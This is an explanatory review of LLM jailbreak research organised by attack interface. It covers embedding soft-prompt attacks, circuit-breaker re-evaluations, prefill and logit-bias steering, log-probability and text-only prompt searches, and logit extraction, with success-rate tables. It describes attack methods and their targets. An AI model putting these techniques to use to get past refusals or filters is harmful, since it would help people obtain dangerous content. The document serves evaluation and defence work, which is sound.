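# How the Attack Interface Changes Measured Jailbreak Vulnerability, and What Follows for Model Release

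## What is an attack interface?

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of text and predicts how it continues. Companies that build chat assistants on such models train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an attack that makes a model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models*, a survey by Yi, Liu and colleagues (2024), defines jailbreaking as designing a prompt that draws a malicious response from the model. The survey's catalogue is wider than this definition, because it includes attacks that use the model's internal scores and attacks that retrain the model, which an attacker cannot do by typing into a chat window.

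An attack interface is the part of a model or system that an attacker can write to or read from, and it determines what the attacker can do. Researchers commonly attack four interfaces: the model's embeddings, its output probabilities (the logit interface), its raw token stream, and an ordinary chat API (the programming interface through which software sends messages to a model). The same model can refuse nearly all harmful requests through one interface and almost none through another, so a reported success rate means little unless the reader knows which interface the attacker used.

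### The path of one request

A chat application stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library for running models, a chat model still only continues a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that serve as its units of text. A chat template therefore combines the messages into one sequence and inserts control tokens that mark where each speaker begins and ends. Only these tokens separate the user's text from the model's. Models differ in their control tokens, even two models fine-tuned from the same base, and a model performs far worse with the wrong ones. Many templates end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead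 of answering it.

A tokenizer then converts the sequence into integers called token IDs. The model looks up each ID in a learned table to get the token's embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the manual for vLLM, an open-source program that serves models, covers this step. If each embedding has *d* numbers, a prompt of *n* tokens becomes an *n* × *d* array.

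The layers of the network transform that array and produce, for the next position, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The software turns them into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. The logarithm of p(i) is the token's log-probability. The software samples one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that ends the answer. The tokenizer turns the result back into text.

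A hosted service usually adds a filter. Anthropic runs safety classifiers, separate programs that look for dangerous content, around its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model's classifiers include one for biology and one for cybersecurity, and a declined request returns a refusal marker and the name of the policy area. The service can stop an answer before it starts or partway through, since Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) describe separate billing for the two cases. *Create chat completion*, the reference for one of OpenAI's chat APIs, lists an option for developers to run a moderation model over both the input and the output. An attack on such a service can therefore fail because the model refuses or because the filter blocks it, and an outside tester often cannot tell which.

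### Where the four interfaces touch the path

Through a chat API, the caller can only send messages with roles and read the replies. The provider applies the template to the messages and returns whatever text passes the filter. Some people control more of the messages than others. On OpenAI's endpoint, a software developer can write the developer instructions and the earlier assistant turns as well as the user's message, whereas a person using a finished app usually controls only the user's message.

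Someone who runs a model on their own machine has raw token access, which means they can bypass the chat template and write the entire token sequence, including control tokens. They can also write the first words of the assistant's answer, which the model then continues. This is called prefill, and it has harmless uses. Hugging Face offers it as a standard feature, for instance to make a model answer in a fixed data format. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, prefill can also supply the first words of that reasoning.

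With embedding access, the attacker skips the lookup table and gives the model the *n* × *d* array directly. According to vLLM, a model can process vectors that match no token in its vocabulary. With *V* tokens in the vocabulary, text of length *n* can produce at most *V*ⁿ different arrays, which are isolated points in a continuous space. Embedding input can also reach the points between them. NVIDIA's serving software also accepts embedding input, and its front end checks the input's encoding and size but skips tokenization. A filter that scans prompts as text would presumably have nothing to scan.

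Logit access exposes the network's final output, just before sampling. According to OpenAI's API reference, a caller can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position of the answer, with their log-probabilities, though not every model supports this.

### Writing and reading

An attacker's access includes both what they can write and what they can read, but the common terms don't clearly separate the two. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes black-box access (send inputs, see outputs), grey-box access (some view of the inner workings) and white-box access (everything, including weights and the ability to fine-tune). Input embeddings and sampling probabilities both fall under grey-box, although they help an attacker in quite different ways. Yi and colleagues classify logit-based attacks as white-box, as does *A Comprehensive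 Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li et al., 2025). Wu, Li and colleagues order white-box attacks from gradients through logits to fine-tuning, but note that logit attacks need less access than gradient attacks. Their order reflects how deeply an attack intervenes rather than how much the attacker must be able to see.

Embedding access mainly lets an attacker write to the model, by submitting inputs that no typed text could produce. Finding useful inputs is far easier if the attacker can also read gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of the input would change the output. Casper and colleagues point out that text prevents gradient-based optimisation because tokens are discrete, and that attacks on a model's internal representations avoid this problem.

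Logit access mainly lets an attacker read more of the model's output. The attacker submits the same prompts as anyone else but gets back a finely graded signal where other users see only an answer or a refusal. Yi and colleagues describe two uses of logits. In one, the attacker reads them to guide a search for a better prompt. In the other, the attacker also writes, interfering with decoding, the step that picks each token, to force the model onto continuations it ranked low. Hosted services have offered a limited form of this write access. OpenAI documents a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to chosen logits before sampling, so that z(i) in the formula above becomes z(i) + b(i). At the extremes, this bans or forces a token.

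### Preparation and delivery

Preparation access is the access attackers have while searching for an attack, and delivery access is what the attack requires when they use it. Casper and colleagues report that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, both hosted models, through white-box search on an open model, then sent the results to the hosted models. These attacks required full access to the open model's weights during preparation but only text input for delivery.

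An attacker can use log-probabilities to search for a jailbreak prompt, but the result is ordinary text that someone without access to the probabilities can paste into a chat. An attack made of embedding vectors is less portable because the target must accept vectors as input. Prefill takes little preparation, but the attacker must be able to write the start of the model's answer. A provider that rejects prefill therefore blocks a way of delivering attacks, whereas one that stops returning log-probabilities removes a tool for preparing attacks on that model but still lets attackers submit finished prompts as text.

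### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama family, and run every step of the path themselves, which gives them all four interfaces. They can leave out the filter and alter the model itself by fine-tuning or other means. The developer cannot see this or recall the copies. A hosted model stays on the provider's servers, and the provider chooses which steps to expose, monitors the traffic and can cut off users. Since October 2026, for example, Anthropic has let companies that resell access to Claude identify their end customers, so that a ban can apply to one customer instead of the whole company. The two categories overlap when a company hosts an open-weight model behind a chat API. Its customers have chat access, and anyone who downloads the model also has the other three interfaces.

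Hosted providers expose less than they used to. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to drop log-probability requests unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so they return no log-probabilities, but GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still return them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Astra also lacks fine-tuning and the older completions endpoint, which took a plain prompt instead of messages. The evidence for Google's models is thinner. In a Google forum thread, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a short reply confirmed that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended.

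Anthropic has also been withdrawing prefill. It once recommended the technique to API customers as a way to control the format of an answer (*Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*). By April 2026, the software vendor Agno was working around its absence in Claude 4.6 and later models (*Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM*, 2026), and in October Anthropic warned that prefill can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. None of these notices gives jailbreaks as the reason. Embedding input is even rarer. A vLLM server accepts it only if the operator enables it, and vLLM's developers advise doing so only for trusted users, saying that a malformed input may crash the server.

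### What a success rate measures

The usual yardstick is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule or another model. For *n* requests,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(r),

where J(r) is 1 if the judge counts the answer to request r as harmful and 0 if it does not. Wu and colleagues ran seven attack methods over 510 harmful behaviours using HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, used 50 requests from another set, AdvBench, with two language models as judges. At that size a single changed verdict moves the ASR by two percentage points. The choice of judge and the number of attempts per request move it as well, often by more.

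Behind the measured rate stands a quantity that nobody observes. Call W(A) the true worst case at interface A: the share of harmful requests for which at least one input possible at A would get a harmful answer. If every input possible at A is also possible at B, then

W(A) ≤ W(B),

because an attacker at B can always fall back on whatever works at A. Three of the four interfaces nest in this way. Every conversation that passes through a chat API reaches the model as a token sequence, which someone with raw token access could submit directly, and every token sequence is an array of embeddings. The true worst case can therefore only stay level or rise from chat API to raw tokens to embeddings, provided the model and the decoding are the same and no extra filter appears along the way.

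Reading log-probabilities makes bad inputs easier to find, but it does not change the worst case because it adds no new inputs. Control over decoding does make the worst case worse, because the attacker can then obtain answers that the model would almost never have sampled.

No test tries every input, and Casper and colleagues observe that a finite number of queries to a black-box system cannot guarantee anything about it without further assumptions. Such queries can show that failures exist but not that there are none. A measured ASR is therefore a lower bound on W, leaving aside the judge's mistakes, and one measured ASR can be higher than another even when the corresponding W is lower.

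Zhang and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1 mini with an established method that reads log-probabilities and with their own method, which sees only text. Both methods had the same starting material. The first succeeded on 56% of requests and the second on 98%. An attacker who can see log-probabilities can ignore them and run the text-only attack, so the worst-case success rate with log-probabilities is also at least 98%. The 56% therefore reflects a poor search rather than a disadvantage of having more access. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the log-probability method triggered the model's defences. On the three other models where they could compare the methods, both reached 100%, so those results can't show whether one method is stronger.

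A high score at a narrow interface is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability at every wider interface that contains it. Testers may only have searched badly if they report a low score at a wide interface. The table shows what each interface gives an attacker and who has access to it.

| Interface | What the attacker writes | What the attacker reads | Who has it in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Any array of vectors in place of the prompt's token embeddings | The answer; gradients as well, if the attacker holds the weights | Anyone running an open-weight model; trusted users of a server whose operator has switched embedding input on |
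| Logit | Ordinary prompts; with control over decoding, also the choice of each next token | Logits or log-probabilities of possible next tokens | Anyone running an open-weight model; API customers of some hosted models, usually for a limited number of top tokens |
| Raw token | The whole token sequence, including role markers and the start of the answer | The answer | Anyone running an open-weight model; in part, customers of hosted services that accept plain prompts or prefill |
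| Chat API | Messages with roles, inside the provider's template | The answer after any filter, or a refusal | Anyone with an account, until the provider restricts it |

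## How vulnerable do models look when attackers can edit embeddings?

The best possible attack through a model's embeddings is at least as strong as the best possible attack through text, and measured success rates for embedding attacks are often 100%. This line of work began with *Soft Prompt Threats*, in which Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) pointed out that researchers had mostly attacked models through text because hosted chatbots accept little else. Some figures differ between the February 2024 preprint and the revised version presented later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, because the two versions use different models, requests and judges.

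### How the attack works

The attacker leaves the model's weights unchanged. They add a few extra vectors after the embeddings of an ordinary harmful request and adjust these vectors until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen sentence, called the target. The target is an offer to help ("Sure, here is a guide…") that contains none of the harmful details. The attacker relies on the model to supply those as it continues the answer.

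Let e be the embeddings of the request, a the added vectors, and y the target, made up of the tokens y(1) to y(m). The attacker looks for the a that minimises

L(a) = − Σ log p(y(k) | e, a, y(1), …, y(k−1)),

where the sum runs over the m tokens of the target. L is small when the model would very probably write the whole target. Gradient descent repeatedly shifts all the numbers in a slightly in the direction that lowers L, whereas text attacks have to try out swaps of whole tokens. Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far the vectors could move, because they wanted to see the model's worst behaviour.

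An individual attack finds a new value of a for each request. A universal attack finds one value of a that minimises the average of L over many requests, and the attacker then reuses it on requests not used in the search. When an individual attack succeeds, it shows that some input makes the model answer that particular request. Universal attacks are more worrying in practice when they succeed, because the attacker can prevent most refusals after a single search.

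### Results on small models

The preprint covers five open models of about seven billion parameters each, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral. An answer counted as a success if it contained none of the phrases on a list of refusal phrases. Individual attacks had cumulative success rates of 99.4% to 100%, and the lowest rate was for Vicuna when the attacker added only one vector.

"Cumulative" means that the testers collected several answers to each request and counted the request as broken if at least one was harmful:

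cumulative ASR = (1/n) × Σ max J(r, j),

where J(r, j) is the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, on answer j to request r, and the maximum runs over all the answers to that request. This way of counting makes a large difference. On Llama 2, Schwinn and colleagues got 68.5% when they scored only the first answer that began with the target, and 100% when they scored cumulatively. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being harmful, a tester who collected 20 answers per request would report about 99%.

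Cumulative scoring is realistic for an attacker who holds the weights, because they can try as often as they like with no provider watching, although they must be able to tell which answers are useful. Cumulative scoring also makes the judge's mistakes matter more. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers would flag at least one of 20 harmless answers about a third of the time.

For the conference version, Schwinn and colleagues switched to requests from HarmBench and a trained judge model, and scored 20 answers per request. Individual embedding attacks reached a 100% success rate on all five models in the main comparison and on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which is about ten times larger. On Llama 2, three automated text attacks had success rates between 0.5% and 34.5%. A fourth text attack, which needs a template fitted by hand to each model, also reached 100%, so the embedding attack's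 advantage over it was mainly convenience and speed. The embedding attack took about a second of computing on average, compared with more than three minutes for the fastest text attack.

The team also compared universal attacks on Llama 2 with fine-tuning, which changes the weights to remove refusals. In the preprint, they optimised the universal attack on 130 requests and tested it on the rest of the set, where it succeeded on 93.6%, compared with 88.8% for the fine-tuned model. The conference version gives 91.6% for the universal attack but still 88.8% for fine-tuning, despite using new requests and a new judge, so the team may not have rerun that baseline. The fine-tuning was also a single short run on 100 examples. These results show that embedding access can do about as much damage as light fine-tuning, but they are little guide to what more extensive fine-tuning could do.

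### Recovering unlearned knowledge

Unlearning is training intended to make a model lose specific knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They asked it 55 questions about the books and checked the answers for keywords. Without an attack, it answered 2 correctly (3.6%). Under a universal embedding attack, it answered 17 correctly (30.9%), close to the original Llama 2's 19 (34.5%). The target sentences contained no answers, so the knowledge must have come from the weights.

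This comparison makes the attack look more effective than it is, though. The 3.6% and 34.5% come from one answer per question, while the 30.9% is cumulative and includes text decoded from the model's middle layers. Using the final layer alone, the attack recovered at most 25.5%. Sampling 100 answers per question without an embedding attack recovered 27.8%, and combining the two methods recovered 38.2%, more than the original model scored with one answer per question. The experiment is good evidence that the knowledge survived unlearning, but much weaker evidence that an attacker needs embedding access to extract it.

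### The circuit-breaker re-evaluation

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse, but leaves it able to produce the harmful answer if an attacker gets past the refusal. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to disrupt the internal activity that leads to harmful text. They fine-tuned a model on two kinds of text and compared its internal representations, h(new), with those of the original model, h(old). On harmful text, the training penalised similarity:

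max(0, cos(h(old), h(new))).

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this pushes the new representations away from the old ones. On harmless text, the training penalised the distance between h(old) and h(new), which keeps the model useful. If the finished model starts to write a harmful answer, its representations move away from the old ones and the answer becomes incoherent.

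Zou and colleagues tested the defence on Mistral and Llama 3 against a range of attacks, including an embedding attack they called "unrealistically strong". The defence reduced the embedding attack's success rate from 92.1% to 15.7% on Mistral and from 80.4% to 9.6% on Llama 3. It lowered benchmark scores for ordinary ability by less than 1%.

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, found these low figures suspicious. In other areas of machine learning, attacks that can change a continuous input without limit should succeed every time. They made three changes to the attack and did no further tuning:

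- They replaced the optimiser, because the original one was very sensitive to its step size.
- They started the search from a meaningful sentence. The original attack started from one repeated character, and the models tended to go on repeating it after agreeing to help.
- They generated an answer at regular intervals during the search, 20 per request, and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful. The vectors changed between answers, so these were answers to 20 somewhat different inputs.

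| Test | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, original attack | 92.1% | 80.4% |
| Circuit breakers, original attack | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Circuit breakers, new optimiser and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Circuit breakers, new optimiser and starting point, 20 answers per request | 100% | 100% |

The interface, the defended models and the evaluation script stayed the same, so the entire rise of 84 points on Mistral and 90 on Llama 3 came from the design of the test. Collecting more answers accounted for slightly more than half of the rise.

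The result depended heavily on counting any harmful answer as a success, so errors by the judge could have inflated it. Schwinn and Geisler read a random sample of 20 answers and found one that the judge had wrongly marked as harmful, but other answers to the same request were harmful, so the attack on it had still succeeded. Among 20 answers marked harmless, they found three harmful ones. They concluded that the judge had probably not overstated the success rate, which seems fair, though the samples are small.

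The defence may still increase the computation an attack needs. In the conference version of their earlier paper, Schwinn and colleagues allowed ten times as many optimisation steps against the circuit-breaker models as against the others. Even so, the attacks took 1.3 to 1.4 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.2 seconds on the undefended models, so the extra time looks trivial, at least for this attack.

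### What a score near 100% tells an evaluator

A score of 100% means that, for every request in the test, some input gets an answer that the judge counts as harmful, so safety training has not removed the behaviour. But the test cannot rank models that all score 100%. Schwinn and Geisler also got 100% on each of the undefended versions of Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral using the same procedure. Such a test is more useful for checking whether the attack works, and Schwinn and Geisler recommend treating reports of high robustness against unlimited embedding attacks with caution.

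To compare models, an evaluator has to measure something that still varies, such as the number of attempts an attacker needs. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a much cruder attack, which adds random noise to the request's embeddings, generates an answer, and repeats with fresh noise until the model complies. The attack uses no gradients, so an attacker may need less read access than the optimised attack suggests. On six models and 100 requests, it eventually succeeded every time.

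The six models look identical by success rate, but they differ in how many attempts the attack took. Five took fewer than two attempts per request on average. Qwen2.5-1.5B took an average of nine, and seven of its requests took more than 20, up to 160. Llama-3.1-8B had refused the most requests without an attack but was among the five that broke quickly, so a model that refuses more plain requests is evidently not always more resistant to noise.

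Dubey and colleagues also ran an optimised embedding attack of the kind Schwinn's team developed. It did worse, with success rates from 58% to 100% and a mean of 81%. On Mistral-7B it succeeded on 70% of the requests, although the model complied with 99% of them without an attack. This looks like another weak search, so the 81% average probably understates what such attacks can do.

The 100% success rate for random noise has a different weakness. The testers checked by hand every answer marked unsafe and put gibberish in a separate category, but they counted partial answers as successes. Some of the requests that were answered only when noise was added were also fairly mild, such as a treatment plan for a patient with AIDS or a bot that recommends stocks.

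### Bounded and unbounded perturbations

Researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit the size of the perturbation δ to some budget ε (‖δ‖ ≤ ε), so that a person would not notice the change. In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) limited changes to the embeddings of HarmBench requests in a similar way. Their strongest attack succeeded on 35.6% of requests for Qwen3-4B, 72.1% for Qwen2.5-3B and 49.3% for Llama-2-7B. Unbounded attacks on Llama 2 reached 100%.

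The budget explains only part of the difference. Ciosek and colleagues wanted faster attacks, and their strongest one used ten optimisation steps, while Schwinn's team used 200. Success rates rose between five and ten steps, from 59.9% to 72.1% on Qwen2.5-3B, so more steps would probably have raised them further.

An attacker who holds the weights has no reason to limit how far the embeddings move, since no person inspects the vectors. A score from a bounded attack is therefore weak evidence about whether a released model is safe. It can help compare models, because it stays below the maximum and shows how far an attacker must move from normal input. Whether that distance tracks robustness more broadly is an open question, which Schwinn and colleagues raised in their preprint and left for later work.

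Larger changes can also make an attack less effective. In the Harry Potter test, large perturbations coincided with garbled text and fewer correct answers. Adding twenty vectors also did worse than adding one (25.5% against 30.9%). Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, where a search with more freedom finds vectors that produce the target sentence but degrade the text after it.

### Compliant answers and useful answers

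Schwinn and colleagues did not check whether the answers were correct, which they list as a limitation. They measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model, and found that attacked models wrote more predictable text than unattacked ones. This suggests the answers were fluent, but repetitive text is also predictable. In one of their printed examples, the attacked Llama 2 was asked how to get away with killing a neighbour and wrote a fluent but irrelevant guide to fraud.

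Measured vulnerability changes when testers grade the quality of a model's answers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compared nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion parameters. It used StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 on how far it complies and how specific and convincing it is. It also discarded any attack setting that cut a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by more than 10%. Without that limit, one fine-tuning attack made Qwen3-8B look more harmful while cutting its test score from 59% to 18%.

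Under these rules, the embedding attack raised harmfulness only mildly on models of seven to eight billion parameters, while the attacks that fine-tuned models on harmful data averaged 0.76 to 0.84. This reverses the order Schwinn's team found, but several differences between the studies could explain it. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 configurations of each attack on each model, while the earlier fine-tuning baseline was one short run. They also graded answers rather than counting successes as Schwinn's team had. Their result is the better guide to how much useful help an attacker gets from each method, at least on small models.

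There is little evidence on newer and larger models. The three studies from 2026 ran embedding attacks only on models with at most nine billion parameters. Hossain and colleagues tested a 32-billion and a 70-billion-parameter model, but only with fine-tuning. Llama-3-70B, from 2024, is still the largest model with a published result in this group of studies, and that result is only a success rate. Tests on small models may also be a poor guide to the quality of large models' harmful answers. After malicious tampering, the 0.6-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 scored 0.76 and the 8-billion version 0.84. They refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were vaguer and less convincing.

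## What does access to output probabilities add?

Few hosted services accept embeddings, but several have returned log-probabilities to ordinary API customers. An attacker can use them to search for a better prompt, or to steer the answer while the model writes it. Log-probabilities seem less necessary for prompt search than earlier work suggested, because some models will give a similar signal in plain text. They help more with steering, but steering also requires control over what the model writes next.

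### Guiding a search and steering an answer

Suppose an attacker changes a few words at the end of a harmful request, and the probability that the model opens its answer with "Sure" rises from 0.1% to 1%. Someone who sees only text would almost certainly get a refusal both times and learn nothing. Someone who sees log-probabilities would see a rise of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) and keep the change. A search guided in this way repeatedly makes a random change to the prompt x, giving x′, and keeps it if

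log p("Sure" | x′) > log p("Sure" | x).

The attacker only has to read numbers, and ends up with a prompt they can reuse.

To steer an answer, the attacker changes the probabilities before the next token is chosen:

log p̃(i) = log p(i) + B(i),

where B(i) is positive for tokens that lead towards compliance and negative for tokens that lead towards refusal. Reading is not enough here, because a chat service normally picks each token itself. The attacker has to run the model, add the bias through the API, or pick each token and have the model continue from the partial answer. They also need this control again for every new answer.

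Steering methods differ mainly in where B comes from. Wu and colleagues describe one that suppresses refusal tokens and favours agreeable ones early in the answer. Other attackers take two related models, one with safety training and one without, and use the difference between their log-probabilities for each token as B (Wang, Hu and Wagner, 2025, *JULI*).

### Searching with and without log-probabilities

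In 2024, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion jailbroke leading models with a search guided by log-probabilities, starting from templates adapted to each model. Zhang and colleagues reran that method as a baseline for a search that uses only the model's text output.

In the text-only search, the attacker shows the model two versions of a prompt and asks which is more likely to get a certain kind of reply. If the model picks the new version, the search continues from it. Asking for a confidence score from 1 to 100 didn't work. In a test with images, Qwen2.5-VL-72B answered mostly 0, 5 or 95, which is too coarse to reveal small improvements. Comparisons were more informative. Zhang and colleagues checked them against this model's real logits and found that it wrongly preferred the new version only when the two versions were close. It rejected real improvements more often, but those errors only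 slow the search.

For the jailbreak test, both searches used the same templates and the same 50 requests. The text-only search had a budget of 200 queries.

| Model | Success before search | Search with log-probabilities | Text-only search | Mean queries, text-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
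| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% | 79.3 |

The 40% on Claude Sonnet 4 shouldn't be attributed to hidden log-probabilities, because Claude Sonnet 3.5 hid them too and the text-only search succeeded on every request there. The search that uses log-probabilities couldn't run on either model, so the table doesn't show how much they would have added.

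The two searches' results differ only on GPT-4.1 mini, where the gap is 42 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's defences, which a push towards "Sure" may trigger more easily than a harmless-looking comparison. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and there are other possible explanations. The log-probability search gets no signal when "Sure" is not among the 20 most likely tokens, the only ones whose log-probabilities OpenAI returns. Even when a prompt makes "Sure" likely, the model can still fail to give a harmful answer. The gap could also come as much from the choice of target as from the kind of signal, because on GPT models the log-probability search aimed for an agreeable opening, while the text-only search aimed to make an apologetic refusal less likely.

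It is also unclear how much the model's comparisons contributed. The text-only search needed fewer than five queries on average on GPT-4.1 mini, from a starting point that already worked on 28% of requests. Trying several random endings might have achieved part of the rise in success, and Zhang and colleagues report no run that accepted changes at random. The templates mattered too. When the team started from a random ending instead, success on Claude Sonnet 3.5 fell from 100% to 78% and the mean number of queries rose to 27.9, while success on Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 100%.

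### Where log-probabilities still help

The jailbreak table leaves out GPT-4o mini because it consistently refused to compare jailbreak prompts, and the text-only search depends on those comparisons. Such refusals would not stop a search that reads log-probabilities, since a refusal comes with log-probabilities too. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse these comparisons and monitoring for long runs of similar queries.

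Both searches were also tried on other attacks, including prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in a document so that an AI agent reading it does something its user didn't ask for. The searches differed by one test case on GPT-4o and on GPT-4o mini, with each ahead on one model. On Llama-3.1-70B, the text-only search was ahead (75.0% against 61.4%).

The image attacks tried to alter a picture slightly so that the model no longer recognised what it showed. Attacks that used log-probabilities succeeded more often on five of six models, often by a wide margin (96.5% against 21.0% on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 87.7% against 50.8% on GPT-4o mini). One likely reason is that an image attack depends on many tiny improvements, each hard to detect by asking, whereas a jailbreak that starts from a strong template may need only a few changes. If so, log-probabilities should also matter more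 for jailbreaks as models improve and the easy templates stop working, though no experiment here tests this.

### Steering with only the top few probabilities

Hosted services that return log-probabilities usually return only the highest few. Wang and colleagues tested whether these are enough to steer an answer. They trained a small network on 100 harmful questions with answers to compute B from the target model's log-probabilities. The network has fewer than 1% as many trainable parameters as the target. On its own it produced repetitive gibberish, so the useful content in the steered answers must come from the target.

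The team simulated several levels of access on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The harmful requests came from two datasets, AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct. GPT-4 graded each answer on a scale from 0 (a direct refusal) to 5 (complete and practical help).

| What the attacker can use | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Top 5 log-probabilities | 2.21 | 1.67 |
| Top 10 | 2.09 | 1.23 |
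| Top 50 | 2.67 | 2.79 |
| Whole vocabulary (about 128,000) | 3.05 | 2.83 |
| Whole vocabulary and the model's weights | 3.44 | 3.13 |

The top 5 scored above the top 10 on both sets, which is probably noise, since the AdvBench score ranged from 2.30 to 2.82 in a separate check with five random starting points. A score of 2 means that the model agrees to help but stays general. Wang and colleagues call the overall decrease "not significant", which seems to understate it. An attacker who sees only the top 5 keeps 68% of the whole vocabulary's gain over the no-attack score on AdvBench, and 54% on MaliciousInstruct, so restricting the view clearly weakens this attack but doesn't stop it.

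Wang and colleagues explain the result by noting that, for several models, more than 85% of the tokens in harmful answers were among the model's top five predictions. That high percentage is not very surprising, because most words in any text are fairly easy to predict from the words before them, and the first half of a harmful answer gives a model a lot of context for predicting the rest.

The attack also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through its API, which gave the team only the top 5 log-probabilities. The average score rose from 0.06 to 3.19. Forcing the answer to open with an agreeable phrase reached only 1.21, so the log-probabilities appear to have added much more than a forced opening. FLIP, an attack that disguises the request and needs only text, reached 1.38. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack's lead over FLIP was small (1.74 against 1.33), and FLIP scored higher under an older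 grading scheme that gives more credit for merely agreeing to help. The team did not compare their method with a text-only search like that of Zhang and colleagues.

Wang and colleagues list top-5 log-probabilities as the only access the attack needs, but the API must also let customers write part of the model's answer (prefill), because the attacker chooses a token, adds it to the answer so far, and asks the model for the next one. A provider that rejects prefill would probably block the attack in this form, even if it still returned log-probabilities.

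Limiting an attacker to the top 5 output probabilities can also matter more when the model has an internal defence. On Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the attack scored 2.35 on AdvBench with full access but only 0.75 with the top 5, compared with 0.41 for no attack.

### Rebuilding hidden logits

A provider that stops returning log-probabilities may still leak them through other features. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) and *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently report such a leak through logit bias, the option that adds a chosen number to a token's logit.

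Suppose the API shows the top five log-probabilities, and R is the model's favourite token. The attacker adds a bias B to some token i far down the list, large enough to lift it into view, and reads the log-probabilities y(i) and y(R). The gap between the original logits is then

z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − B.

If the API shows no log-probabilities, the attacker can raise the bias on token i until the model outputs i instead of R. The bias at which the model switches equals the gap between their logits. The best method Carlini and colleagues found without log-probabilities needed 3.7 queries per logit, compared with 0.25 when the top five log-probabilities were visible. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering every logit at one position in the text would take about 370,000 queries instead of 25,000.

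Finlayson and colleagues found a way to reduce the number of logits an attacker needs. A typical model computes all its logits from a much shorter list of d internal numbers, so once an attacker has worked out how the logits are related, d of them determine the rest. With d = 4,096, each later recovery needs about 1/24 as many logits. Attackers can also share the initial work of finding that relationship.

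Both teams wanted to learn about the models, such as their internal size, and neither tried a jailbreak with the recovered logits. A jailbreak search would need far fewer logits, because the attacker only has to follow one or two tokens, such as "Sure". Locating one logit gap to within 0.1 in a range of 100 takes about ten yes-or-no queries (2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000). By this rough estimate, hiding log-probabilities while keeping logit bias means each step of a search takes about ten times as many queries. Random variation in the replies would raise the number further, and Finlayson and colleagues saw such variation in OpenAI's API.

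After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the problem, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the extraction or make it more expensive. Providers can block queries that use both logit bias and log-probabilities, since combining them makes the extraction about ten times cheaper. They can also replace logit bias with a list of banned tokens, or remove it. Finlayson and colleagues expected removal to work, because they knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues warned that it might not be enough, since other sampling controls might leak the same information. Removal would also affect developers who use logit bias for harmless purposes, such as controlling the format of an answer.

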